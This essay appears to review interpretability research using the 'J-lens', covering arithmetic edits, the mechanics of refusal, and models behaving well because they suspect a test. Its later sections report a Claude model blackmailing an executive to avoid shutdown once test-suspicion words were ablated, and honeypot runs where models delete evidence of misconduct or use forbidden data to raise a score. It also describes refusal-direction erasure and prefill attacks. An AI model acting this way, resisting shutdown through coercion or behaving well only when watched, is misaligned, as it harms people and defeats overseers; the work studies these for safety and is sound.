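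The school method might accurately describe how a model adds when it writes out the steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tests this directly with four-digit sums worked column by column. The text states the carry into the next column, and the experimenters can change that carry while keeping the rest of the arithmetic the same. If the model uses the written carry, its next digit should change to match. Someone who studied only addition without written steps would underestimate how far a model can follow the method it describes.

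### Forty-eight failures with number words

Number edits failed most clearly in the earlier test that applied one swap, such as France for China, to many different questions. Country swaps usually worked, month swaps sometimes did, and animal swaps rarely did. None of the 48 trials with number words, twelve for each of four questions, succeeded at normal strength. After a failed swap, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original word, though the answer for the replacement often appeared lower on its list of likely answers.

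To predict success, the researchers measured a concept's "workspace loading" in the unedited model. This is the cosine similarity between the activation h and the concept's J-lens vector v,

(h · v) / (|h| |v|)

averaged over the positions of the concept and of the answer. It measures how closely the activation points in the concept's direction. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest.

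Doubling the swap's strength only partly makes up for low loading. In the earlier toy case, where the source and target weights were 2.4 and 1, a double-strength swap changes them to −0.4 and 3.8, which overshoots in both directions. With weak weights of 0.3 and 0.1, it gives −0.1 and 0.5, so the target is still weak. Setting the target to the strength it has in prompts where the model clearly uses it would be more informative.

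Number swaps don't always fail, since exchanging 21 or 42 for 63 changed the answer to the longer sum. The model had computed 21 and 42, whereas the 4 and 17 in the failed swaps were given in the prompt. A given number is available at its own token from the first layer, so a circuit could read it before the workspace begins. But this difference isn't enough to conclude that the J-space carries only computed numbers, because the countries were also in the prompt and swapping them worked very well. Arithmetic circuits may read their inputs earlier than circuits that recall facts about countries, though these experiments don't test that.

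### Outside the lens or outside the workspace

The researchers offer two explanations for the results with number words: the model may compute with small integers outside its workspace, or the numbers may be in the workspace but in directions that don't match the J-lens vectors for their names. The second explanation would most obviously apply to concepts with no single-token name. Nanda points out that many models split numbers into separate digits, but he would still expect a model that has computed twenty-two to have a direction for it. In Claude, 21 and 42 have their own entries, so for small numbers the question is whether the model calculates with the name's vector.

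Ostrow and colleagues give a mathematical reason why it might not be. They show that each J-lens vector is a mixture of more basic directions:

v_w = Σ_i σ_i a_iw m_i

Here m_i is a direction along which disturbances travel coherently through the network, σ_i is the strength of the response, and a_iw is how much the response favours the word w. Later layers could use one of these directions by itself, even though no word corresponds to that direction alone.

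Suppose the vector for "four" is m₁ + m₂ and the vector for "five" is m₁ − m₂. An activation of 2m₁ is the sum of these vectors, so the lens shows "four" and "five" equally. Swapping their coefficients changes nothing because both are 1, even though the whole activation lies in the J-space and later layers may depend heavily on m₁, which might represent "a small number".

Number representations in real models may have this structure. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* describes evidence that models encode numbers partly by their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. A direction for "ends in 5" would contribute to the vectors for 15, 25 and 35, so exchanging 25 and 35 would not change the last digit.

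A failed swap or an empty readout therefore shows at most that the lens cannot reach a computation. Showing that the computation lies outside the workspace takes further evidence. The same applies to the tasks that survived broad ablation. The case for computation outside the workspace is stronger for line-length counting, where researchers found the other format in which a Claude model holds the count and changed the model's behaviour by editing that format.

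### Vectors for concepts without a token

Gurnee and colleagues built an extension, the template lens, that could help separate the two explanations. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, and λI is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. The result is a direction that distinguishes contexts where the model is about to say the word from contexts where it isn't. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution and the probability of the word depended only on them, this direction would match the average gradient of that probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures. Neither condition holds exactly,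 so the match is only approximate.

The template lens shows that some failures come from missing names. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changes the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens vectors for the fragments "tch" and "beeth" does not. Across 112 concept pairs, J-lens swaps became much less successful as names grew longer, while template swaps did not. On single-token concepts in the same set, template swaps did modestly better than J-lens swaps.

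To apply this to arithmetic, a researcher could build template vectors for small numbers and use them to repeat the 48 failed trials. If one vector for "four" changed the answers to all four kinds of number question, and adding it to a user's message led the model to report a thought about four, then the number was in the workspace and the J-lens had missed it. If each question needed a different vector, and the model could report none of them, that would be good evidence for separate circuits outside the workspace. If a vector worked across questions but the model couldn't report it, the result would be hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that the two properties occur together.

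The template lens learns from contexts in which a word is about to appear, so it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers and skips the steps before it. A successful swap might then insert the answer directly, so the test should use questions whose answer isn't itself a number, such as the first letter of the number's name. If no template vector worked, the result would be hard to interpret, because the templates might also have missed the right direction.

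Outside researchers can already try a version of this with the Hugging Face collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*. It provides J-lenses for eight models and a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B, the model on which Wang and Reid repeated the 192 trials.

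## Refusing a harmful request

Researchers have known since 2024 that changing a model's activations along a single direction can make it decline or comply with a request. It is still unclear whether that direction works through words in the workspace or through a circuit that doesn't involve words. This is the reverse of the problem with arithmetic, where researchers could read the numbers inside a model but often couldn't change the answer by editing them.

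A refusal involves at least three steps: recognising that the request is harmful, deciding to decline it, and wording the reply. These steps can vary separately. A model may recognise harm and comply anyway, or decline a harmless question because it lacks the information to answer. It can also decline the same request with an apology, a warning or a change of subject.

Nanda suggests that information enters a shared format when many circuits might need it, which gives a rough prediction for each step of a refusal. Many circuits could use the fact that a situation is dangerous, for instance to warn the user, recommend a doctor or explain a refusal. The decision to decline may affect only how the reply starts, so a dedicated circuit could handle it. The wording has to pass through the output vocabulary in any case. On this view, recognising the danger is the step most likely to depend on the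 workspace, and an experiment on one step may reveal little about the others.

### Danger in the readout

The overdose example comes from a comparison between a production Claude model and the base model that Anthropic trained it from. A base model has learned only to predict text, and post-training teaches it to answer as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues gave both models the same message and read their activations at layer 58, at the word "is" in "all my pain is gone". Only the post-trained model's readout distinguished the doses, with words such as "dangerous" and "WARNING" for 8,000 mg. The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

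The researchers tested whether this result held beyond a single example by writing three small sets of prompts. The user innocently describes a hazardous situation in the first set, mentions a recent death while asking about something practical (such as how to preserve a relative's letters) in the second, and asks the model to think about the answer to a question in the third. For each prompt, the researchers listed a few words that would indicate the expected reaction, then recorded the best rank those words reached during the user's message and during the model's reply. In the nine bereavement prompts, "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" came at the top of the readout in both models once the reply had begun. The post-trained model was more likely to have them at or near the top during the user's message. The hazard prompts and the questions gave the same pattern.

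This is good evidence that the post-trained model recognises danger early, and in words. Without an edit, it can't show that this recognition causes a cautious reply. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the base model wrote similar replies to the same prompts, although the relevant words mostly appeared only after the reply had started. Early recognition therefore can't be necessary for a cautious reply in every model. If an edit removed "dangerous" from the post-trained model at the word "is", the model might work out the danger again when it began to answer.

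The base model's readout may also be blank because the model is still predicting the user's next word as it reads the message, and "dangerous" is of little use for that. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model, which never has to write the user's side of the conversation, can use those positions to prepare its own response. The overdose message also contains no harmful request, and a good reply to it is a warning, so the example concerns only the first of the three steps.

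In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens just before the first word of a model's reply to measure whether it had recognised a harmful request. They compared 313 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, with harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about killing a computer process. For each prompt, they counted how many of the J-lens's top 100 words at each layer came from a fixed list of safety words. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher count than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across six open models, this score distinguished those with strong safety training from those with weak training.

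However, the list of safety words mixes words for risk and illegality with words for refusing. A model that stopped preparing to say "cannot" would score lower even if "dangerous" were as prominent as before. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (Mosafer, 2026) reports that the score collapsed in a model altered so that it no longer refused. The alteration could therefore have destroyed the model's recognition of danger, or only its readiness to refuse.

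Mosafer also trained four small models to refuse and measured a similar score before and after. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the refusal rate rose from 5% to 96% while the score fell from 0.73 to 0.54, close to chance. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the refusal rate rose from 28% to 99% and the score rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Taken at face value, the smaller model's results mean that it learned to refuse without a representation of danger that the lens could detect, as we would expect if refusal took an automatic route.

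I would not put much weight on it.

Each of these two results comes from a single training run, and rescoring Mosafer's main set of models with random halves of the word list moved their scores by up to 0.37, more than either change here. A high refusal rate also doesn't require a model to recognise harm, since a model that declined everything would reach 100%. Mosafer also tried a version of the training that penalised harm-related words in the readout. This could have shown whether refusal can develop without those words, but the safety score and the refusal rate were both almost the same as after ordinary training.

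### The refusal direction

The best-known causal result on refusal predates the J-lens. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in the residual stream that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. Erasing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones too.

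"Mediated" here means that the effect of a harmful instruction passes through this direction. The effect might also pass through the workspace, because a refusal direction can have a J-space component and a remainder, like the vectors for "rugby" and "ant" in the earlier experiments. Either part might cause the refusal. Several routes might also converge on this direction. Erasing it would then stop refusals whichever route had produced them, so the experiment would not show which route the model had used.

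*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) later found several such directions in the same model by optimising their effect on refusal instead of averaging activations. It also showed that two directions at right angles aren't necessarily independent, because later layers can turn a change along one into a change along the other. The paper therefore counted two directions as independent only if intervening on one left the effect of the other intact. The same problem made the clamp necessary in the two-hop experiment, and it would arise again if someone split a refusal direction.

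*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) tested how many dimensions an edit needs to control refusal reliably. One dimension was enough for refusals that come from safety training, though several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals in other contexts, even five were too few. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including safety refusals, responses to incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

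Many directions can have one effect if they all feed the same later circuit. Suppose that circuit responds to the activation's component along some direction d. Adding a vector r at strength α changes its input by

α (r · d)

If three refusal directions have inner products with d of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, then adding them at strengths of 1, 1.6 and 4 gives the same push of 0.8. All three look like equally good refusal directions when the strength can be chosen freely, although the model may normally use only one of them. A J-space component and a remainder could both pass such a test for the same reason. Comparing them therefore requires reporting their effects both with the components set to equal sizes and with each at the size it has in real activations.

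Refusal also seems to be spread over many layers. A LessWrong post, *refusal is redundantly distributed not localized a per layer*, reports that no single layer is necessary for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If that holds more widely, an edit limited to the workspace layers could leave refusal unchanged because earlier or later layers compensate for the edit.

### Recognising harm without declining

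*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports one direction in a model's activations for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will decline it. Harmful requests usually lead to refusals, so to separate the two, the researchers asked the model whether an instruction could cause harm. A model that recognises harm should answer yes, while one that is merely inclined to decline should answer no. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the judgement. Prosvirnin and colleagues summarise the work as showing that attacks that get round a model's safety training can suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

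This separation limits what we can infer about behaviour from a readout. If "dangerous" appears in the readout, the model may have recognised harm, but a model can represent harm and still comply. Recognition could therefore be fully readable even if the decision whether to refuse is automatic.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suggest how the steps connect. Features for particular kinds of harm, learned in pretraining, feed a general feature for harmful requests, which forms during fine-tuning and promotes refusal. This is consistent with the overdose comparison, where the base model had presumably learned about overdoses but only the post-trained model had an assessment ready while processing the prompt. The analysis predates the J-lens, so it doesn't show whether the general feature lies in the J-space.

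Lindsey and colleagues also examined a prompt that made the model spell out a dangerous word from the initials of other words. The model started to answer before it had put the word together, then continued partly because it was in the middle of a sentence. It refused when it began a new sentence. Detecting "dangerous" in the model's internal state mid-sentence would therefore have been a poor way to predict the next few words.

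A model's decision to refuse can depend on suspicion of a test as well as on harm. Such suspicion also bears on whether a model declines to blackmail someone. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) edited neurons associated with a model's written remarks about being tested. On questions where the model made no such remark with or without the edit, its refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% after a matched edit to random neurons. Because the edit removed no remarks on these questions, a loss of remarks can't explain the drop. Either an unwritten suspicion affects refusal, or the same neurons affect both the remarks and refusal.

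### The wording of a refusal

Some parts of a refusal direction mainly affect how a model declines. The eleven directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* differed mainly in how they made the model decline. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. Adding the direction for either kind generally made models decline more requests they would otherwise have answered, with the largest effect in Llama models and the smallest in Gemma. The choice of direction also shifted the reason the models gave.

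*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) traced a similar effect through the layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It split the refusal direction into a part associated with dangerous content and a part associated with deflecting questions about the model itself. The deflection part had an effect from layer 9 onwards, while the dangerous-content part had one only from layer 20. Suppressing the dangerous-content part at layer 31 changed the framing of refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings such as "This is a dangerous request".

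In an early workspace layer, the word "dangerous" may therefore represent the model's assessment of the request, while in a late one it may be part of a sentence the model is about to write. A swap that covers both early and late layers could change the reply by altering either the assessment or the planned wording.

### Putting refusal words back

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, came closest to a causal test of refusal with the J-lens. They were looking for a defence against prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. Because the request doesn't change, they could follow the model's assessment of it as the forced reply went on.

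They made one list of words for refusing, such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and one for harm, such as "illegal", "harmful" and "dangerous". They used the J-lens to turn each word into a direction at each layer, then reduced each list to a few main directions. To make the two signals comparable, they measured each in standard deviations above its average on harmless prompts. Both signals weakened during the forced reply. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level of a harmless conversation, but the harm signal was still above it. The refusal signal recovered more strongly when an attack failed than when it succeeded.

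This supports the separation between recognition and refusal, using directions tied to words. But part of the decline has a simpler explanation. Refusals usually come at the start of a reply, so once the model has begun by apparently agreeing, it has less reason to say "sorry", while words about danger can still be relevant several sentences later. We would also expect the stronger recovery in failed attacks if the model was about to write a refusal, whatever had caused the refusal.

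The defence measures both signals just before the reply begins. If either is high enough, it adds enough of each refusal direction to reach a target set for that direction, in layers from 40% to 85% of the model's depth. A control used random directions instead. Two other comparisons used the logit lens on the same list of words and an ordinary refusal direction based on the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows how often attacks on StrongREJECT requests succeeded, first with a short forced opening and then with a 500-token one.

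| Model | Nothing added | Random directions | Refusal words, logit lens | Average difference | Refusal words, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.2% / 90.4% | 49.5% / 80.5% | 25.2% / 79.9% | 1.3% / 4.5% | 1.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.7% / 92.3% | 0.3% / 0.3% | 1.9% / 2.6% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% / 91.7% | 45.4% / 59.1% | 8.3% / 31.9% | 1.0% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.0% |
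| Qwen3-8B | 67.7% / 90.7% | 34.5% / 53.0% | 4.8% / 13.7% | 4.8% / 17.9% | 3.8% / 11.5% |

The J-lens directions work as a defence, and on three of the models random directions are much less effective. The J-lens directions also cause few mistaken refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, the refusal rate stayed at 7.6% for Llama and rose from 12% to 16% for Gemma and from 6.0% to 6.4% for Qwen3.5.

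The result is much weaker evidence about the workspace, mainly because of the words Yang and colleagues chose to add. Adding "sorry" in layers that extend to 85% of the model's depth may act directly on the wording, and a model that has written "Sorry, I can't" will usually go on to refuse. In this respect, the experiment resembles the soccer swap more than the spider swap. The harm directions would have provided the equivalent of "ant", but the researchers never added them to the activations and used them only to decide when and how strongly to intervene.

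The edit is also unnaturally strong. The target for each refusal direction is two or three times the larger of that direction's measurement and the harm measurement at the start of the reply. If refusal measured 2 standard deviations and harm 1.5, a multiplier of 3 would give a target of 6, well above anything the model had produced by itself. The edit therefore shows how the model responds to an exaggerated signal, and the natural signal might have much less effect.

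The ordinary refusal direction does almost as well on most of the models. It may work because it contains a J-space component full of refusal words, or because it feeds a circuit that doesn't use those words. Only splitting the direction into its J-space component and the rest could distinguish the two explanations.

The Gemma row shows a problem with the measure. Random directions stopped nearly every attack on that model, although they are very unlikely to have represented refusal. An attack counts as successful only if a classifier finds harmful content in the new text, so a reply that went off topic or became garbled would count as a successful defence. A test of refusal needs to count refusals and check that the text still makes sense.

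### When one route covers for another

If a model still refused after the workspace part of its refusal was removed, the refusal wouldn't have to be automatic, because a second route might take over from the first, as in the film-review example. The invented numbers below show how this differs from two routes whose effects add. In both columns, the intact model refuses 90% of harmful requests.

| Edit | Refusals if the routes add | Refusals if the routes are redundant |
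|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Workspace part removed | 55% | 85% |
| Remainder removed | 40% | 85% |
| Both removed | 5% | 5% |

Suppose an intact model refuses 90 of 100 requests and answers the other 10. In the additive case, 35 of the refusals depend only on the workspace, 50 depend only on the remainder, and 5 happen whatever the researcher removes. Removing the workspace lowers the refusal rate by 35 points, removing the remainder lowers it by 50, and removing both lowers it by 85, the sum of the separate losses.

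In the redundant case, both routes would catch the same 75 requests, and each would catch 5 more that the other misses. Removing either the workspace part or the remainder would then lower refusal by only 5 points. A researcher who removed only the workspace part would conclude that refusal barely depends on the workspace, while one who removed only the remainder would conclude that it depends on little besides the workspace. Only removing both would reveal the redundancy, because refusal would fall by 85 points, compared with 10 for the two separate losses added together.

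Routes can also work in series. If recognition of harm passes through the workspace and an automatic circuit then makes the decision, removing either might lower the refusal rate to 5%. Each would appear to account for all 85 points, and the two losses would add up to 170. A total well above the effect of removing both suggests that the parts depend on each other.

Adding workspace contents can reveal a route that removing them misses. In the redundant case, the workspace route is sufficient to produce a refusal for 80 of the 100 harmful requests, but removing its contents lowers refusals by only 5 points. If the route worked the same way in harmless conversations, adding the same contents there would raise refusals from 5% to 85%.

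He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, found this pattern in a small language model they built with an explicit workspace. One part of the model tracks who holds each object, and another tracks where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both kinds of information, which the parts of the standard version can exchange only through the workspace. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 percentage points. In a version where the parts had also learned to exchange information by a second route, switching off the workspace made it look almost unnecessary, but transplanting a message from a different input showed that the model still used the workspace.

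Their transplants also show whether the receiving part uses a message or merely repeats it. Suppose Jeff holds the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers insert a message from another input, in which Bill holds the football and is in the kitchen. If the receiving part ignores the message, the answer is "room". If it passes on the other input's answer, the model outputs "kitchen". If it takes only the name "Bill" from the message and looks up his location in its own memory, the model outputs "hospital". In the standard version, 97% of transplants produced "hospital". The model has only 6.9 million parameters and has nothing to do with refusal, but the design would address the main weakness of *J-Anchor*, which can't distinguish a model that uses a representation of danger from one that has only received the word "sorry".

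### A test for refusal

No published study seems to have split a refusal direction into a J-space component and a remainder and then applied the clamp that Gurnee and colleagues used for two-hop questions. The closest precedent for the split is *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), which divided an activation difference in another way. It compared a direct request with the same request put as a question and then affirmed, in 13 cases where the change of form had affected refusal. Adding back the whole activation difference restored refusal in 12 cases. Adding back only the part aligned with the change from statement to question restored it in 11, and adding back only the rest restored it in none. With 13 cases, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 25%, but the contrast is still large.

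A similar test for the J-space could start with two vectors. The harm vector would come from matched messages that differ only in danger, such as the two doses of Tylenol. The refusal vector would come from harmless requests that a model mistakenly declines, compared with similar ones that it answers, so that it contained as little harm as possible. Gradient pursuit would then find the J-lens vectors that best fit each one. For refusal, the researcher should go further and sort those words into two groups, which gives three parts:

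r = r_harm + r_decline + r_rest

r_harm contains words such as "dangerous", r_decline contains words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and r_rest is whatever the J-lens vectors don't express. The sorting matters because if adding r_decline made the model refuse, that would be as unsurprising as making it say "rugby" by adding "rugby".

The researcher would add each part to harmless requests, in the early workspace layers, and count how often the model declined or gave a warning. They would test each part at its natural size and again with all parts scaled to the same length. A set of J-lens vectors for unrelated words, such as "rugby" and "citrus", would be a better control than random directions. The researcher would then repeat the edit with r_rest, clamping the harm words at their values from the unedited run but letting "sorry" rise.

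| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| r_harm produces refusals, and r_rest does so only without the clamp | Recognised danger reaches the decision through the workspace |
| r_rest produces refusals even with the clamp | Another route leads to refusal without readable danger |
| Both of these parts produce refusals, with or without the clamp | Two routes are each sufficient |
| Only r_decline produces refusals | The J-space edits reached the wording but not the decision |

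The content of the replies would help to interpret these results. If adding r_harm to a question about cleaning an oven makes the model warn about hot surfaces or fumes, later circuits must have combined the danger with the subject, much as the receiving part in He and Wu's model combined "Bill" with its own memory. A stock apology would be consistent with an edit that affected only the wording. The researcher could also ask the model in a separate run whether the request might cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did, to see which of the three parts changes its judgement and which changes only its behaviour.

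Adding content can show only that a route is sufficient, not how much the model normally relies on it. To test that reliance, a researcher would give the model the 8,000 mg message while holding the danger words in the workspace at their values from the 1,000 mg message, then check whether the reply still contained a warning. The experiment should then hold the remainder fixed instead, and finally both parts together, because if either part alone can produce the warning, only the joint edit will remove it. The doses are a convenient test because the measured outcome is a medical warning, so the experiment needn't produce any harmful text.

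About 300 prompts would be enough for a useful answer. If the clamped remainder produced refusals on 6% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4% to 9%, compared with 2% to 12% for the 90 prompts in the reasoning experiment. The test also needs a model on which the J-lens has been shown to reach the workspace. *J-Anchor* shows that published lenses for several small open models can identify directions that affect refusal, but it doesn't show that swaps redirect reasoning in those models. Wang and Reid's two-hop swaps often worked on Qwen3.6-27B, so a failure to change refusal there would be more informative than one on a model where exchanging "spider" and "ant" also fails.

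## Behaving well because a test is suspected

Gurnee and colleagues removed words like "fake" and "simulation" from the workspace and counted how often the model still refused to blackmail someone. These words suggest that the model thinks it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

### Leverage, threat and survival

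Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns from the messages that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. It could threaten to reveal the affair unless the executive cancels the shutdown.

"Fake" and "fictional" appear in the readout early in the prompt. As the model reads about the affair, the readout contains "leverage", "compromise", "scandal" and "black", the first fragment of "blackmail". "Threat", "survival" and "preservation" appear at the shutdown announcement, and "destruction" and "death" appear at a timestamp showing that little time remains. At the last position before the model begins to write, the readout includes "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution".

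The researchers interpret this sequence as the model spotting an opportunity for blackmail, seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence and considering coercion. But most of these words would also occur to someone only following the plot. A thriller reader who learns of an affair thinks of leverage without wanting to use it. The unedited model never attempted blackmail, so these words alone are a poor predictor of an attempt.

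The researchers also built an "oracle lens", which uses two additional trained models to turn an activation into short phrases. On the same transcript, with Haiku 4.5, it produced "personal leverage over him" at the end of an email and "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at the timestamp. The second phrase is better evidence that the model connects the shutdown with itself, but it doesn't show an intention to act. The researchers don't report editing "leverage" or "survival", so the effect of these concepts on the model's decision is unknown.

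### Removing twenty-eight words

The researchers did test words that suggest artificiality. They looked through the top 20 words of the readouts on six blackmail prompts and picked 28 words and fragments that clearly did so, including "fictional", "scenario", "benchmark", "mock" and "hypoth". They then ablated the J-lens vectors for all 28 at every token position in the workspace layers, and ran each prompt 30 times with and without the ablation.

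Without it, the model wrote in its reasoning in 71% of runs that the situation was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. With it, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 runs. In those 13, it treated the shutdown as real and concluded that blackmail was its only option.

Thirteen of 180 is about 7%, with a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small counts, of roughly 4% to 12%. Zero of 180 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Both figures assume that the runs are independent, but runs that share a prompt tend to turn out alike. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same prompt, then 180 runs carry about as much information as

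180 / (1 + 29ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce 180 runs to about 46 and widen the interval to roughly 3% to 18%. Because all six prompts are about blackmail, even the wider interval says little about other kinds of misconduct.

The increase is evidence that the model behaves well partly because it recognises the scenario as artificial, and that J-lens vectors carry this recognition. In mediation terms, part of the effect of the scenario's artificial appearance passes through the workspace.

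The model did not resort to blackmail in the other 167 edited runs. In most of them it argued that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation, and the researchers conclude that its good behaviour does not come solely from suspecting a test. The experiment doesn't show how the ethical judgement influenced the decision. It might have done so through words such as "wrong" or "illegal", which the edit left in place, or through a refusal direction that matches no word. The model's stated reason can't settle this, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 didn't reveal how it added.

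Some suspicion may also have remained after the edit. The list includes "testing" but not "test", and ablating a J-lens vector probably removes only part of a concept. *No space like J space*, a LessWrong post, suggests that models also have an "automatic" awareness of evaluations, which this ablation would not remove. According to the post, this awareness is probably shallower, more like a vague sense that a prompt resembles a test than a conclusion drawn from particular clues. On that view, a realistic scenario would avoid triggering the automatic awareness but not the reasoned kind.

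That is speculation, but researchers could test it. They could train a probe to distinguish test prompts from real conversations and remove the J-space component of the probe's direction, as with the earlier probe for verb tense. If the probe still classified the blackmail prompts as tests after the ablation, and also removing the probe's direction made blackmail more common, some of the model's suspicion would lie outside the J-space.

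### What else the edit may have changed

The researchers chose the 28 words from readouts on the same six prompts they used to measure blackmail. They selected the words for their meaning, not their effect on the model's behaviour, so the selection should not have inflated the result. However, the edit is tailored to these prompts, and a different scenario might bring up other signs of suspicion.

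A more serious problem is that words like "fake" aren't only about tests. In another experiment, the researchers examined a sparse autoencoder feature whose J-lens readout includes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". It responds to hoax science papers as well as to the blackmail prompt. When the researchers suppressed it, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. Doubt about a document and suspicion of a test therefore seem to share a representation, and the ablation may have made the model more credulous in general, including worse at spotting a fraudulent invoice.

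The list also contains "scenario", "hypoth" and "simulate", which could help the model think through the consequences of sending a threat. A model that was worse at this might attempt blackmail more often, regardless of whether it believed it was being tested.

A good control would ablate 28 unrelated words that are equally prominent in the same readouts. Neither the main account of the experiment nor the appendix on evaluation awareness reports such a control, so it is unclear how much of the increase would follow from removing any equally prominent words.

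Stated suspicion probably fell from 71% to 3% partly because the ablation extends into the late workspace layers, where removing the vector for "scenario" makes the word harder to write. This could also affect the model's behaviour, because the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a statement that the situation is "clearly a test of my ethics" may influence everything that follows. The edit might therefore change the behaviour by keeping that statement out of the text, without changing any assessment the model had already made.

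In about 52 of the unedited runs, the model did not say that it suspected a test. If not saying so were enough to produce blackmail at the 7% rate, we would expect about four attempts in those runs, but there were none. This result and the earlier neuron-editing experiment on refusal are weak evidence that unstated suspicion also holds the model back, but four expected attempts are too few to establish it.

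### Earlier edits to the same model

Anthropic had already suppressed evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 by other means. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments with fourteen vectors. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers pushed the model's activations away from one vector at a time, at every token position.

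They tried this on three sets of prompts that give the model a chance to misbehave. In one honeypot scenario, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when nobody will log the deletion.

| Prompts | Unedited model says it is a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions with a vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
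| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, the researchers also suppressed ten random features, scaled to the same length as the other features. These edits reduced stated awareness less and produced no misaligned actions. This control, of a kind the J-lens experiment lacked, makes general damage a less likely explanation for both results. The top figure of 8–9% still overstates the support for the hypothesis, since it is the highest of fourteen results and the researchers had tuned the strength of the edits to maximise their effects. Most of the vectors produced misaligned actions on 1–5% of the prompts or on none.

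The two experiments complement each other. The system card's vectors may include both J-space components and remainders, so that experiment can't show whether suspicion acts through the workspace. The J-lens ablation tests this, but without a control. The experiments also overlap somewhat, because Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features of the kind Anthropic suppressed were active on emails designed to draw the model into blackmail.

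Anthropic also took 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an unedited earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved. Among responses that did not mention a test, the activity of four of the awareness features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Suspicion therefore seems to affect behaviour even when the model is not edited, but it accounts for little of the difference in behaviour between responses.

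The model seems to retain its rules even when its awareness of being tested is suppressed. In one longer simulated task, it had access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". The unedited model left the data alone. With "fake or suspicious content" suppressed, the model wrote that using the data would violate the policy, then used it to improve its score. In these longer tasks, most of the additional misconduct involved complying with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of the model's own.

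Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles, in which case it could behave well without deliberately trying to pass. To investigate this, a researcher could check whether ablating "fake" and "fictional" also lowers words such as "ethical" in the readout, and whether restoring those words stops the blackmail.

Another possibility is that some of the vectors combine evaluation awareness with good conduct, so that suppressing one suppresses both. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but vectors can have associations that aren't clear from their labels. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering the open model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to sycophancy raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering with features related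 to scheming. If noticing a test and wanting to please the tester are also linked in Claude, removing one might weaken the other.

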